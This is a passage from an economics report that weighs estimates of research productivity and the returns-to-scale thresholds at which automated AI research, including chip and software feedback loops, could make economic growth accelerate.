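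If λ were zero, r would also be zero and the threshold would be 1. TFP would still grow, but investing more output in research would not speed up that growth.

The test had a poor chance of detecting a real effect because the data contain so little independent variation, so p = 0.13 shouldn't be read as evidence that research doesn't matter. When Erdil and colleagues applied the same test to a chess program, where the effort series was much less smooth, they did find an effect. There are also good reasons outside this dataset to think that people who look for new ideas find more of them than people who don't. But the test does undermine the precision of the estimate. The standard error of 0.056 is calculated on the assumption that λ is positive and that spending on intellectual property, divided by graduates' wages, is the right measure of the effort that raises TFP. Erdil and colleagues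 say that readers who doubt this have little reason to trust the 0.32.

### Guzey and colleagues' criticism

Guzey and colleagues had already criticized that measure in 2021, partly because it ignores talent. Bloom and colleagues address this objection in their paper by arguing that less talented researchers earn less, so dividing a budget by wages counts each of them as less than one full researcher. Guzey and colleagues reply that pay varies far less than ability does. In 1976, for example, the engineer Steve Wozniak, who was about to co-found Apple, earned $25,000 a year at Hewlett-Packard, when the average for men with a four-year degree was $20,516.

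They give a hypothetical case to show how far this could distort the numbers. Ten brilliant people produce all the ideas in a field until another industry hires them away. The field replaces them with 1,000 ordinary researchers at a fifth of the pay. Measured effort rises 20-fold, although the field may be producing no more ideas than before.

An error in this direction would mean that true research effort grew less than 23-fold, making r higher and the threshold lower. If the average ability of researchers halved between the 1930s and the 2000s without their pay reflecting it, r would be about 0.40. The appendix's adjustment of one point a year is nearly the same size, about a factor of 2 over seven decades. For r to reach 0.5, ability would need to have fallen by a factor of about 3.7. That seems like a lot for the whole economy, even if it happened in particular fields, but neither side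 has measured it. Erdil and colleagues also cite Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who argue that dividing by wages may not fully account for newly added researchers being less productive than existing ones.

Direct counts of researchers give some support to the effort measure. Bloom and colleagues report that the number of full-time-equivalent researchers in the United States follows nearly the same path as their spending series. They also tried wider counts, since American firms use ideas from abroad. The number of researchers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rose 3.4-fold from 1981. With China and Russia included, it rose 1.9-fold between 1994 and 2015. They report that these wider counts imply a similar or larger fall in research productivity. However, counts of researchers do not address the point about talent.

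### Is TFP the right measure of progress?

Guzey and colleagues object even more strongly to TFP as a measure of technology. It fell by about 2% in the United States between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16% and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Applying Bloom and colleagues' method to that decade gives negative research productivity, which would mean that researchers were destroying technology.

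A bad decade matters less in an average over 70 years. A more lasting problem is that TFP misses free products. Wikipedia replaced printed encyclopedias and is far more widely used, but because it is free, measured output lost the encyclopedias' sales and gained almost nothing. Guzey and colleagues conclude that official statistics miss a large part of innovation.

They are probably right, but their point weakens the 0.32 figure less than it weakens the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. A free encyclopedia may be worth a great deal to its readers, but they can't invest that value in machines or research, as the feedback loop requires. A measure that leaves out that value is therefore close to the right one for this purpose.

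The spending measure has the opposite fault, because it includes films, music and software that probably do little to raise TFP. If such work is a growing share of the total, the effort aimed at production has grown less than 23-fold. An automated economy that directed its AI researchers mainly at production could then have an r above 0.32.

In Jones's breakdown of US growth, higher productivity contributed 1.3 percentage points, of which about 0.3 came from better matching of workers to jobs rather than from new ideas. Removing the same fraction of TFP growth would lower Erdil and colleagues' 0.27 to about 0.21 and raise the threshold to 0.79.

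Guzey and colleagues' last main objection is that US TFP since 1950 looks more like a straight line than an exponential curve, with each year adding roughly the same amount rather than the same percentage. They argue that Bloom and colleagues find falling research productivity partly because they define an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage. For computer chips between 1971 and 2014, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold if an idea adds a fixed number of transistors, but fell 18-fold if an idea adds a fixed percentage.

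The definition matters much less for the economy as a whole. TFP has grown only about 3.3-fold since the 1930s, so even if an idea adds a fixed amount to TFP, research productivity still fell about 12-fold. The definition doesn't affect r, which is calculated from the percentage rises in productivity and effort, and these are the same however progress is divided into ideas.

In a short reply published with Guzey and colleagues' essay, Bloom and colleagues agree that ideas have no natural unit and say this is why they study exponential growth. They add that if TFP has grown only linearly while research effort grew exponentially, exponential growth is getting even harder to achieve. Matt Clancy of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, reviewed the debate for the OECD in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* and reports "considerable consensus about what the data show".

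But the reply only defends the view that β is above zero. The threshold depends on how large β is, and linear growth would matter a good deal to that. If TFP keeps rising by the same amount each year while research effort keeps growing at a constant percentage rate, the ratio of the two growth rates falls over time. With TFP growth at its 2000–2014 rate of 1.01% a year and effort still growing at 5.15%, r would be at most about 0.20, and the threshold at least 0.80.

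## Other estimates of research returns and the thresholds they imply

Bloom et al. and Erdil et al. both compare US productivity with US research spending. Other data and equations give thresholds ranging from slightly below zero to 1.

Data from rich countries imply a threshold fairly close to 0.68. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, report that the number of researchers in 18 developed countries doubled between 1980 and 2010, growing about 2.3% a year. TFP in those countries grew by around 1% a year until 2000 and then slowed. Dividing TFP growth by researcher growth gives an r of at most 0.43 and a threshold of at least 0.57. Counting researchers avoids having to choose a wage to divide research spending by. But the count leaves out China, and including its fast-growing research workforce would lower r and raise the threshold.

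Research productivity has also fallen outside the United States. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy describes work by Boeing and Hünermund, who found that sales growth per researcher fell about as fast at German firms as at American ones, and much faster at Chinese ones. Miyagawa and Ishikawa found that TFP growth per researcher fell in manufacturing in all five countries they studied, but their results for information services were mixed.

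### The case for a threshold near zero

One argument for a threshold near zero rests on two meta-analyses, which combine many earlier studies. In *Spillovers in the production of knowledge*, Neves and Sequeira (2018) averaged estimates of the "spillover", the percentage by which the flow of new ideas rises when the stock of existing ideas is 1% larger. Their average was close to but below 1. The spillover equals 1 − β, so if it were 1, sustaining a given percentage growth rate would never get harder. In *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, Sequeira and Neves (2020) averaged estimates of λ and got about 0.2, which implies heavy duplication of research effort.

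Erdil and Besiroglu use these results in an appendix on how population growth limited economic growth in the past. They set the spillover at 0.8 and λ at 0.2. That makes β 0.2 as well, so

r = 0.2 / (1 − 0.8) = 1

The paper doesn't give the threshold, but it would be zero, so growth would accelerate even if doubling every worker and machine raised output by only 5%. The paper's main text uses an r of 0.32.

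The figure of 1 is fragile because it comes from dividing by a small number. With λ at 0.2, r is 0.5 if the spillover is 0.6, and 2 if the spillover is 0.9. *The Production of Knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2017), an earlier version of their work, reported a confidence interval for the spillover that extends above 1, where r has no finite value. When knowledge and research effort grow together, a study that overestimates the spillover tends to underestimate λ, so the errors partly cancel in that study's r. Errors don't cancel this way in the figure of 1, because its two averages come from separate analyses.

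A bigger problem is that many of these studies measure knowledge by counting patents. Suppose TFP rises by θ% when the stock of patents rises by 1%. Substituting this into the idea production function leaves λ unchanged but divides β by θ, so r must be multiplied by θ before it is used in the condition r + d > 1.

US data give a rough idea of the size of θ. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, report that patents in force grew by 2.41% a year between 1968 and 2019, and the effective number of researchers by 2.45%. In patent units, r is therefore almost 1, the same as in the meta-analyses. TFP growth averaged 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 and 1.01% from 2000 to 2014. If it was around 1.2% over the period of the patent data, TFP grew only about half as fast as patents, which puts θ at about 0.5. With θ at 0.5, r falls to 0.5 and the threshold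 rises from zero to 0.5. This conversion is only approximate, because not every study in the meta-analyses uses patents. Neves and Sequeira find lower spillovers in studies that measure knowledge in other ways, which fits the explanation.

The long-run history of TFP is hard to reconcile with the higher figure. If λ and β were both 0.2, the 23-fold rise in US research effort since the 1930s should have raised TFP growth from 1.82% a year to about 2.7%, even after allowing for the rise in TFP itself, but growth fell to 1.01%. After the conversion, β is 0.4 and the growth rate should have risen by 16%, which is closer to what happened but still a rise instead of a fall.

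λ needs no conversion, so it can be combined with TFP data. Repeating Bloom and colleagues' calculation with λ at 0.2 instead of 1 gives a β of about 1.0 and an r of about 0.20, which puts the threshold at 0.80. This argument for a threshold near zero therefore depends on the spillover estimate alone. The meta-analysis of λ, used with TFP, points the other way. An average of 0.2 may be too low, though, since Sequeira and Neves found higher values in studies that measure research effort by counting workers.

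### Have researchers become less able?

Ekerdt and Wu calculate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. Guzey and colleagues did not estimate the size of this decline.

They attribute most of the fall to the expansion of college education. About 10% of American workers had a degree in 1960, compared with 37% in 2017. If the most able people were already going to college in 1960, the larger pool of graduates from which researchers were later recruited was less able on average.

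Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from pay. Earnings among graduates became more unequal as their numbers grew, as one would expect if the range of ability had widened. Among workers they followed from 2010 to 2015, researchers who left research earned about 8% less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of becoming researchers are less able than the average researcher.

This correction can change r a great deal. Ekerdt and Wu put growth in the number of researchers at 2.6% a year. A 49% fall in ability over 57 years subtracts about 1.2 percentage points a year, so effective research effort grew by only 1.4% a year. In their example, with TFP growing at 1.5%, r rises from 0.58 to about 1.08 and the threshold falls from 0.42 to −0.08. A negative threshold means growth would accelerate even if extra workers and machines added nothing to output directly, because research alone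 would sustain the feedback.

The correction is much smaller in Bloom and colleagues' data, where research effort rises 23-fold and halving that still leaves a rise of more than 11-fold. In Ekerdt and Wu's data, the number of researchers rises only about 4.4-fold, so halving it removes nearly half of the growth rate. Applying a 49% fall in ability to Bloom and colleagues' figures gives an r of about 0.40 and a threshold of 0.60.

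Much of the difference between the two datasets probably comes from their starting dates. In a supplement updated in July 2026, Ekerdt and Wu find that their count is consistent with Bloom and colleagues' series after 1960. If so, research effort must have grown much faster before 1960 than since. This is a reason to prefer the longer period, because the early surge in research may have kept TFP growth high for decades, and an estimate that starts in 1960 attributes that growth to the slower rise in effort that followed. The example's 1.5% TFP growth is also somewhat high. At 1.2%, the corrected r is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.14.

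The supplement extends the estimate to 2021 and finds that ability had fallen by 52.6% by then. Resampling the data 1,000 times moves this figure by only a few points. But resampling doesn't test the model's main assumption, that selection accounts for the entire rise in pay inequality among graduates. New technology, for example, could also have increased inequality by raising the pay of the best workers. According to the supplement's sensitivity figures, if a tenth of the rise had another cause, the estimated fall in ability would shrink by roughly 15%.

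Ekerdt and Wu offer several checks that don't depend on this assumption:

- **Test scores.** They compared two groups of Americans, whom surveys began following in 1979 and 1997. Scientists and engineers in the later group scored lower on a military aptitude test, and their scores varied more. Other workers showed no such change.
- **The college wage premium.** In their model, graduates' pay advantage would have been about 32% higher if graduates' ability had not fallen between 1960 and 2000. Carneiro and Lee had earlier estimated about 30%.
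- **Patents.** Inventors who first patented in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations early in their careers than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year.

The patent result is the weakest of these. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that later inventors may have been less experienced rather than less able, partly because each generation has more to learn before it can contribute. This extra learning would be a form of ideas getting harder to find, which should be counted in β.

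Selection into research lowers the average quality of human researchers as their number grows, but it would not affect an automated economy, where the thousandth copy of an AI researcher is as able as the first. An r calculated from human headcounts includes this loss of quality, so the corrected r is the better one to compare with the threshold. The size of the correction is still uncertain, but it is fairly clear that it raises r.

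### Research also needs equipment

Growiec and colleagues object to a different part of Bloom and colleagues' equation, the assumption that researchers are the only input to research. They add research capital, such as laboratories and computers, and measure output by patent applications. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 to 0.8 between capital and researchers, so neither easily replaces the other. With both inputs included, research productivity shows no downward trend. They conclude that finding ideas takes more and better equipment, but that ideas have not become harder to find as such.

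This corresponds to a β of 1, because Growiec and colleagues measure the number of new patents rather than the percentage growth of the stock. If each unit of research input keeps producing the same number of patents, those patents are a shrinking fraction of a growing stock. A β of zero, which would make growth accelerate at any d, would require each unit of input to keep producing the same percentage growth. If doubling both inputs also doubles the number of patents, λ is 1 and r is again 1 in patent units, or about 0.5 in TFP.

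An automated economy could still accelerate if research needs equipment, because investment can supply laboratories as well as AI researchers. But the need for equipment affects how r should be measured. In Growiec and colleagues' data, research capital grew by 3.4% a year and the number of researchers by 2.1%. If TFP grew by 1.2%, r is 0.57 counting only researchers and 0.35 counting only capital. Combining the two would put the threshold between 0.43 and 0.65. Counting only researchers therefore overstates r, including in Ekerdt and Wu's figures.

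However, Growiec and colleagues build the capital series from total R&D investment, which in the US national accounts includes researchers' pay. The series therefore partly measures past research labour, so 3.4% may not be the growth rate of equipment.

### How much TFP growth comes from research?

All these conversions to TFP assume that research causes TFP growth. Growiec and colleagues cite a study by Baqaee and Farhi that attributes about half of US TFP growth between 1997 and 2015 to better allocation, as firms with high markups gained market share. If that growth did not come from new ideas, r is lower than it appears.

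Removing half of TFP growth after 1997 from Erdil and colleagues' simple calculation changes the long-run estimate only slightly, lowering r from 0.27 to about 0.25 and raising the threshold to 0.75. Removing half of all TFP growth since 1948 would lower r to 0.14 and raise the threshold to 0.86, but Baqaee and Farhi's figure doesn't cover the earlier decades.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, separate research from growth more directly. They built a 45-year panel of patenting by US firms and examined how research inputs relate to patents, then how patents relate to growth. Patents per unit of R&D input increased, and the percentage rise in patents from a 1% rise in inputs stayed flat or rose. The link between a firm's patent growth and its labour productivity growth was also fairly steady, but the part of firms' growth that patents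 don't explain declined.

This suggests that research is as effective as ever, but whether that lowers the threshold depends on what the unexplained part is. Suppose, as a rough calculation over Bloom and colleagues' whole period, that research always contributed the same amount to TFP growth and something else caused the slowdown from 1.82% to 1.01%. Research effort grew by 4.3% a year.

If the economy has lost a second source of growth, research contributed only 1.01% a year all along, so r is 1.01/4.3, or 0.23, and the threshold is 0.77. If research instead contributed 1.82% a year throughout and a new obstacle now subtracts from growth, r is 0.42 and the threshold is 0.58. Fort and colleagues' results don't show which of these happened.

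The distinction matters for what AI researchers could achieve. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the US think tank Economic Innovation Group (EIG), points out that if lower gains per researcher were the main constraint, adding researchers would be enough to restore rapid productivity growth. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. In that case AI researchers could produce many more inventions without a matching rise in output, and r would be low. The steady link that Fort and colleagues found between patents and productivity is some evidence against this, at least for the firms that own the patents. It is weaker evidence about the whole economy, because a firm can gain from a patent partly at its rivals' expense.

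Patent counts also need careful interpretation. Growiec and colleagues note that firms may have become more inclined to patent their inventions, or that the average patent may be worth less than it used to be. They repeated their analysis with breakthrough patents and with quality-adjusted TFP, and report that the results largely hold.

### Research spread over more products

Schumpeterian growth models, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, offer another explanation of why growth stayed flat while research effort rose. As an economy grows, firms make more kinds of products and divide their research among them. Progress depends on the effort that goes into each product, so

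growth rate of A ∝ (I/N)^λ

where N is the number of products. β is zero in this equation. More researchers have not raised growth because there have been more products for them to work on.

The threshold in such a model depends on what determines N after automation. If N follows the human population, effort per product rises with output, and growth accelerates at any positive d. If N rises in exact proportion to output, effort per product stays constant, TFP grows at a steady rate, and growth accelerates only if d reaches 1. This second result holds only if the proportionality is exact. If a 1% rise in output brought only 0.9% more products, effort per product would still rise, and growth would eventually accelerate at any positive d.

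Measurements of single products are the best test of whether research productivity falls, because the number of products cannot explain a fall within one of them. Clancy, citing Bloom and colleagues, reports that research effort on corn and soybeans rose at least 6-fold, yet their yields grew no faster. This is strong evidence that β is above zero for those crops. But for long periods, steady research effort on cotton and wheat sustained steady growth in their yields.

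Economists still disagree about whether Schumpeterian or semi-endogenous models fit whole economies better. In 2017 Neves and Sequeira observed that most recent contributions favoured the Schumpeterian models, but concluded from their own wider survey that the semi-endogenous model "cannot be neglected". Erdil and Besiroglu cite later work by Kruse-Andersen and Herzer in which the semi-endogenous model better fits data on output, productivity and research intensity.

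### Which values of r are well supported?

The table includes rough calculations from the studies' data as well as figures that follow directly from their estimates.

| Evidence | r | Threshold | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analyses, used directly | 1 | 0 | Patents measure productivity |
| Meta-analyses, converted to TFP | 0.5 | 0.5 | TFP grows half as fast as patents |
| λ of 0.2 with Bloom and colleagues' data | 0.20 | 0.80 | Duplication is very severe |
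| Ekerdt and Wu, their example | 1.08 | −0.08 | Selection explains all the rise in graduates' pay inequality; TFP grows 1.5% a year |
| Ekerdt and Wu's fall in ability with Bloom and colleagues' data | 0.40 | 0.60 | Selection explains all the rise in graduates' pay inequality |
| Researchers in 18 rich countries | up to 0.43 | at least 0.57 | Ideas from other countries matter little |
| Growiec and colleagues' inputs, TFP growth of 1.2% | 0.35–0.57 | 0.43–0.65 | Research causes all TFP growth |
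| Half of TFP growth after 1997 from reallocation | 0.25 | 0.75 | Reallocation added nothing before 1997 |
| Fort and colleagues' finding, extended to the 1930s | 0.23–0.42 | 0.58–0.77 | Research contributed steadily to growth |

Values of r between about 0.25 and 0.5 have the broadest support, with evidence from research spending, headcounts in several countries, and patent data converted to TFP. These estimates are not fully independent, since they all rely on TFP and mostly compare two series that rose together. Their agreement still makes a threshold between 0.5 and 0.75 more credible than any single estimate would.

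Much less evidence supports a threshold near zero. The meta-analyses imply one only if patents are used as a proxy for productivity, and Ekerdt and Wu's data imply one only with fast TFP growth and a starting date of 1960. A threshold of 1 requires either that research has no effect on TFP or that the number of products grows exactly as fast as output.

Within the supported range, selection is the correction with the most direct evidence and the clearest relevance to AI systems that can be copied. It lowers the threshold from 0.68 to about 0.6. Severe duplication or growth from reallocation could cancel that reduction, but there is less evidence on how large those effects were over the whole period.

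## Several research sectors that speed one another up

The figure of 0.32 describes research as a whole, in an economy where better computer chips are one improvement among thousands. After automation, chips and software would determine how many AI workers a given amount of output could buy. Research on chips and software would then matter far more than it does today, and past returns in both fields look much higher than 0.32.

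### Research returns by field

Computer chips are the extreme case. Bloom and colleagues found that chip density grew about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, while research productivity fell about 7% a year. That makes β 7/35, or 0.2, and r about 5, so each doubling of research effort eventually raised density 32-fold. Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole only because the industry was adding researchers so quickly.

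| Field | r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 5 | – |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Stockfish chess program | 0.825 | 0.53–1.13 |
| Whole US economy | 0.32 | – |
| Wheat yields | – | 0.15–0.27 |
| Corn yields | – | 0.14–0.22 |

The figures for chips, crops and the whole economy come from Bloom and colleagues, and the software figures come from Erdil and colleagues. SAT solvers are programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming finds the best plan under fixed constraints. The software ranges are 90% intervals, except for Stockfish, where the range is the estimate plus or minus two standard errors of 0.15 each.

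Stockfish has the best data. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements, taken between 2013 and 2024, of how much computing the program needed to reach a given playing strength. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran each day to try out changes. The resulting r of 0.825 is not reliably different from 1, the value above which software progress could keep accelerating by itself if AI did all the research.

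The other four software estimates are much rougher. For each field, Erdil and colleagues had a single figure for progress over a period of 4 to 21 years, which they combined with counts of people publishing on the subject. Their prior for r was very broad, with a 90% interval from about 0.03 to 37.5. The one observation per field narrowed this range a lot, but they warn that nobody can check whether the model fits with so little data.

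The figure for chips may also need converting, as the patent figures did, because it measures transistor density. If 1% more density gives only 0.5% more useful computing, the r that matters for the supply of AI workers is 2.5.

### Partial automation with one research sector

A simple baseline helps to show what separate chip and software sectors add. Take the model with one research sector, and let AI do only some of the tasks. If tasks combine in Cobb-Douglas form, growth accelerates if

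accumulable share of production + r × accumulable share of research > 1

The second term is smaller than r because investment can add AI researchers but not human ones.

As an illustration, suppose that capital earns 35% of income and that people do all the research at first. AI then takes over a fraction f of the human tasks in both production and research. The condition becomes

0.35 + 0.65f + 0.32f > 1

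so f has to exceed 67%. (The 76% given earlier for Aghion and colleagues' model is higher because it includes tasks that machines already do.)

If AI already does all the research, the share needed in production is about half, as calculated earlier. Automating production has the larger effect. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating it would raise growth dramatically even if people still did the research.

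### The network model

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single research sector with a network of sectors, where progress in one makes research in others more productive. Better chips, for example, let the same budget run more AI researchers, who can work on software, medicine or the next generation of chips. The paper uses "explosive" for growth that is faster than exponential, which this report calls accelerating growth.

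The model has a technological feedback loop and an economic one. In the technological loop, AI workers improve chips and software, which increases the number of AI workers without extra spending. In the economic loop, extra output pays for more chips and more research. Growth accelerates if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express the general condition for accelerating growth with a matrix. Each entry is the percentage by which yearly additions to one stock, such as software efficiency, increase when another stock, such as chips, is 1% larger. Growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue is above 1. Roughly, this means that if the stocks start in the right proportions, raising them all by 1% raises the yearly additions to them by more than 1%. With two stocks,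 ideas and inputs, the condition reduces to r + d > 1.

For their calibration, Davidson and his co-authors took research returns from Bloom and colleagues and from a study of language-model algorithms by Anson Ho and others. They give the main results in a later column for general readers, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*:

- If AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector, growth accelerates once that share reaches 13%.
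- Automating 8% of tasks is enough to double the steady growth rate.
- Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on acceleration as automating a task in the production of final goods.

The 13% is about a fifth of the baseline's 67%. In a separate simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere made output infinite within six years.

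### Why the share falls from 67% to 13%

A much simpler version of the network gives the same 13% and shows where it comes from. In this version, the number of AI workers equals the stock of chips multiplied by chip quality and by software efficiency. If AI does a fraction f of the human tasks in a sector, a 1% rise in the number of AI workers raises the sector's labour input by f%.

Research returns are 5 for chips and 0.32 for research outside chips and software. For software, 1 is a reasonable value. Cunningham and colleagues get it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Efficiency and inputs each roughly tripled every year.

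A 1% rise in the number of AI workers then has these eventual effects:

- Chip quality rises by 5f%.
- Software efficiency rises by f%.
- Output rises by 1.49f%, of which f% comes from extra labour in production and 0.49f% from better general technology. (These are 0.65f and 0.32f, each divided by 0.65 because some of the extra output becomes capital.)

Extra output pays for more chips, so all of these effects increase the number of AI workers again, by a total of 7.49f%. Growth accelerates if this is more than the original 1%, so f has to exceed 1/7.49, or about 13%.

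| Research that AI speeds up | Total effect of 1% more AI workers | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| General research only (the baseline) | 1.49f% | 67% |
| General and software research | 2.49f% | 40% |
| General, software and chip research | 7.49f% | 13% |

Most of the difference comes from chips. The estimate for general research hardly matters, because leaving it out raises the required share only to 14%. For the same reason, it matters little that the economy-wide 0.32 already includes some of the benefits of better chips.

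If the automated share differs between sectors, the condition is

f(goods) + 0.49 × f(general research) + f(software research) + 5 × f(chip research) > 1

By this calculation, automating a task in chip research counts five times as much as automating one in goods production, rather than ten times as in the column. A factor of ten would require an r of 10 for chips, and the equal share needed would then be 8% instead of 13%, so a factor of five fits the 13% better.

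The formula also fits the six-year simulation. With software research fully automated and 5% of tasks automated elsewhere, the left-hand side is 1.32. Software research alone contributes 1, which is already at the threshold.

Automation has a much larger effect on growth near the threshold than far below it. In the simplified model, automating about 7% of tasks doubles the steady growth rate, close to the 8% that Davidson and colleagues report. At 10% automation the growth rate is 3.6 times its original level, and at 12% it is almost nine times.

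### What the network does to the 0.68 threshold

When AI does all the work, the extra sectors also lower the returns to scale that production needs for growth to accelerate. If the returns to chip and software research add up to more than 1, AI workers can improve themselves at an accelerating rate on a fixed budget. Diminishing returns in factories can't stop this acceleration, but they would limit how much it raises output.

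Much lower returns would still reduce the threshold substantially. Suppose the two returns add up to 0.5. Each 1% rise in chip spending then eventually leads to 2% more AI workers, because the first 1% brings another 0.5% through better chips and software, then 0.25%, and so on. If the exponent on ordinary capital stays at 0.35, growth accelerates when d is above about 0.36, compared with 0.68 in the one-sector model. If the two returns add up to only 0.25, d has to exceed about 0.52.

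These lower thresholds depend on better technology making AI workers cheaper. If an AI worker always costs the same amount of output, as Erdil and Besiroglu assume, the threshold is still 0.68.

### Will chip research keep paying off this well?

At the 13% threshold, AI does only a small part of the work, so the number of AI workers has to rise about 180-fold to double the labour input in each sector. The loop can sustain itself only if that doubling eventually leads to another 180-fold rise. In the simplified model it does, because chips become 32 times better, software becomes twice as efficient, and output rises 2.8-fold, and these gains multiply to about 180.

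The 32-fold improvement in chips is the least certain of these. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort rose 18-fold and density more than a million-fold. For r to stay at 5, another 18-fold rise in effort would have to produce an equally large improvement. Transistors can't shrink below the size of a few atoms, so much of that improvement would have to come from other changes, such as new materials, designs or ways of stacking circuits. The historical record comes from a period when transistors could still shrink, so it doesn't show how much improvement these alternatives would bring.

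The table shows the share of tasks that AI would have to automate in every sector if returns were different.

| r for chips | Software r of 0.5 | Software r of 1 | Software r of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 13% | 13% |
| 2.5 | 22% | 20% | 18% |
| 1 | 33% | 29% | 25% |
| 0.32 | 43% | 36% | 30% |
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 33% |

If chip research became no more productive than research in general, the required share would be 36%, nearly three times the headline figure but still about half the baseline's 67%. Even with no further progress in chips, 40% would be enough if the return to software research stayed at 1.

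The r of 5 might also be wrong for the past. It is effectively a ratio of growth rates, and estimates made this way can be far off. For Stockfish, this method gives an r of about 2.4, almost three times the 0.825 that Erdil and colleagues get from their full model. The method should work better for chips, because density grew at a fairly constant rate for more than four decades. If the estimate for chips were also three times too high, AI would have to automate 24% of tasks.

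Research effort is also difficult to measure. Chip progress draws on optics, chemistry and better scientific equipment, and a count of chip researchers misses much of that work. Erdil and colleagues warn about such omissions and quote Bloom and colleagues, who say they gave up on a similar study of lighting because they couldn't identify all the relevant research. If part of chip progress comes from other fields, automating chip research alone would achieve less than the r of 5 implies. The problem is smaller if AI automates the other fields too.

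*Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, from Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates by judgement that once AI does the research, the software loop has about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, the chip technology loop about 65%, and the production of more chips about 80%. The 50% fits a software r near 1. But an r of 5 would put chip technology far above its threshold, so the 65% makes sense only if there is considerable doubt that past returns will continue.

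### Can computing power replace researchers?

The 13% result also depends on AI workers being able to make up for a lack of people. At the threshold, people still do 87% of the tasks they do now, and the Cobb-Douglas form lets research effort keep growing even if the number of people never rises. Davidson and his co-authors acknowledge in their column that this form rules out bottlenecks, where human tasks hold everything else back. In their paper, automating further tasks fast enough can overcome bottlenecks, but then the automated share has to keep rising and 13% is no longer enough.

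Benjamin Jones (2025), one of Aghion's co-authors, models how much AI could speed up progress in fields from cancer treatment to software design. The speedup depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit progress. The 13% figure covers only the share of tasks, and the same share could have very different effects in chip design and in drug trials.

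*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* makes a related objection to models in which quantity can always replace quality. Such models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, lead author of OpenAI's first GPT papers. The paper calls this implausible and distinguishes efficiency from capability. Greater efficiency means the same computing power can run more AI researchers, while greater capability lets AI do tasks it couldn't do before. If some research tasks require talent that no number of weaker researchers can replace, the loop needs more capable AI as well as cheaper chips.

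Research also needs computing power for experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists this need and the need for training data among the things that could slow software progress even with an automated workforce. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, with final training runs taking the rest. They also report that Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily researchers and experimental computing can replace each other, but the results were inconclusive.

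This is a more serious problem for software progress on a fixed stock of chips than for the full network, where extra output can buy more chips for experiments. It could still delay acceleration for years while companies build chip factories and power plants.

The software r of 1 has a similar weakness, because researchers achieved the past gains while training compute was growing 4- to 5-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many algorithmic improvements mainly help very large models. In an extreme version of their model, better algorithms eventually stop helping unless training compute grows too. Software progress would then depend on the supply of chips, and the simplified formula, which adds the two returns together, would overstate what software can contribute by itself.

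Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether AI currently contributes enough to its own development to sustain acceleration. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that sustained acceleration requires each extra point on the index to raise research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and engineers at the company reported becoming about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% per point. Meeting the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain.

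Even the 9% is probably too high, since it relies on engineers' estimates of their own productivity, which Cunningham and his co-authors think were inflated. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect appears to be increasing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In an Anthropic comparison from April, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

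The calculation covers only the software loop. Taken at face value, 9% per point is a little under 60% of what that loop would need. In the simplified network, AI would then have to automate about 7% of tasks in the other sectors for growth to accelerate, or about 18% if r for chips were 1. Both percentages are probably too low, because they rely on the engineers' estimate and ignore bottlenecks.

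They also assume that an AI system that gets better at AI research gets better at other work to the same degree. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrower acceleration is more likely in the near term, concentrated in tasks whose results a computer can easily check, such as programming and mathematics. AI research could then speed up while the rest of the economy changed little, and the economic loop would stay weak. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. About nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

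## Measured returns to capital and labour, and the share of fixed inputs

Most estimates of research returns imply a threshold between about 0.5 and 0.75. Whether an automated economy would exceed it depends on d, the returns to scale on accumulable inputs. Nobody can observe that economy yet, but economists have often measured returns to scale in today's firms and industries. They can also estimate d from the income that land and natural resources earn.

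### The replication argument

The replication argument gives a theoretical reason to expect d to be near 1. A second copy of the chip factory, with as much land and energy as the first, would at least double output, with perhaps a slight further gain if each factory specialised. Applied to the whole economy, the argument implies that d would be 1 or more if investment could raise every physical input.

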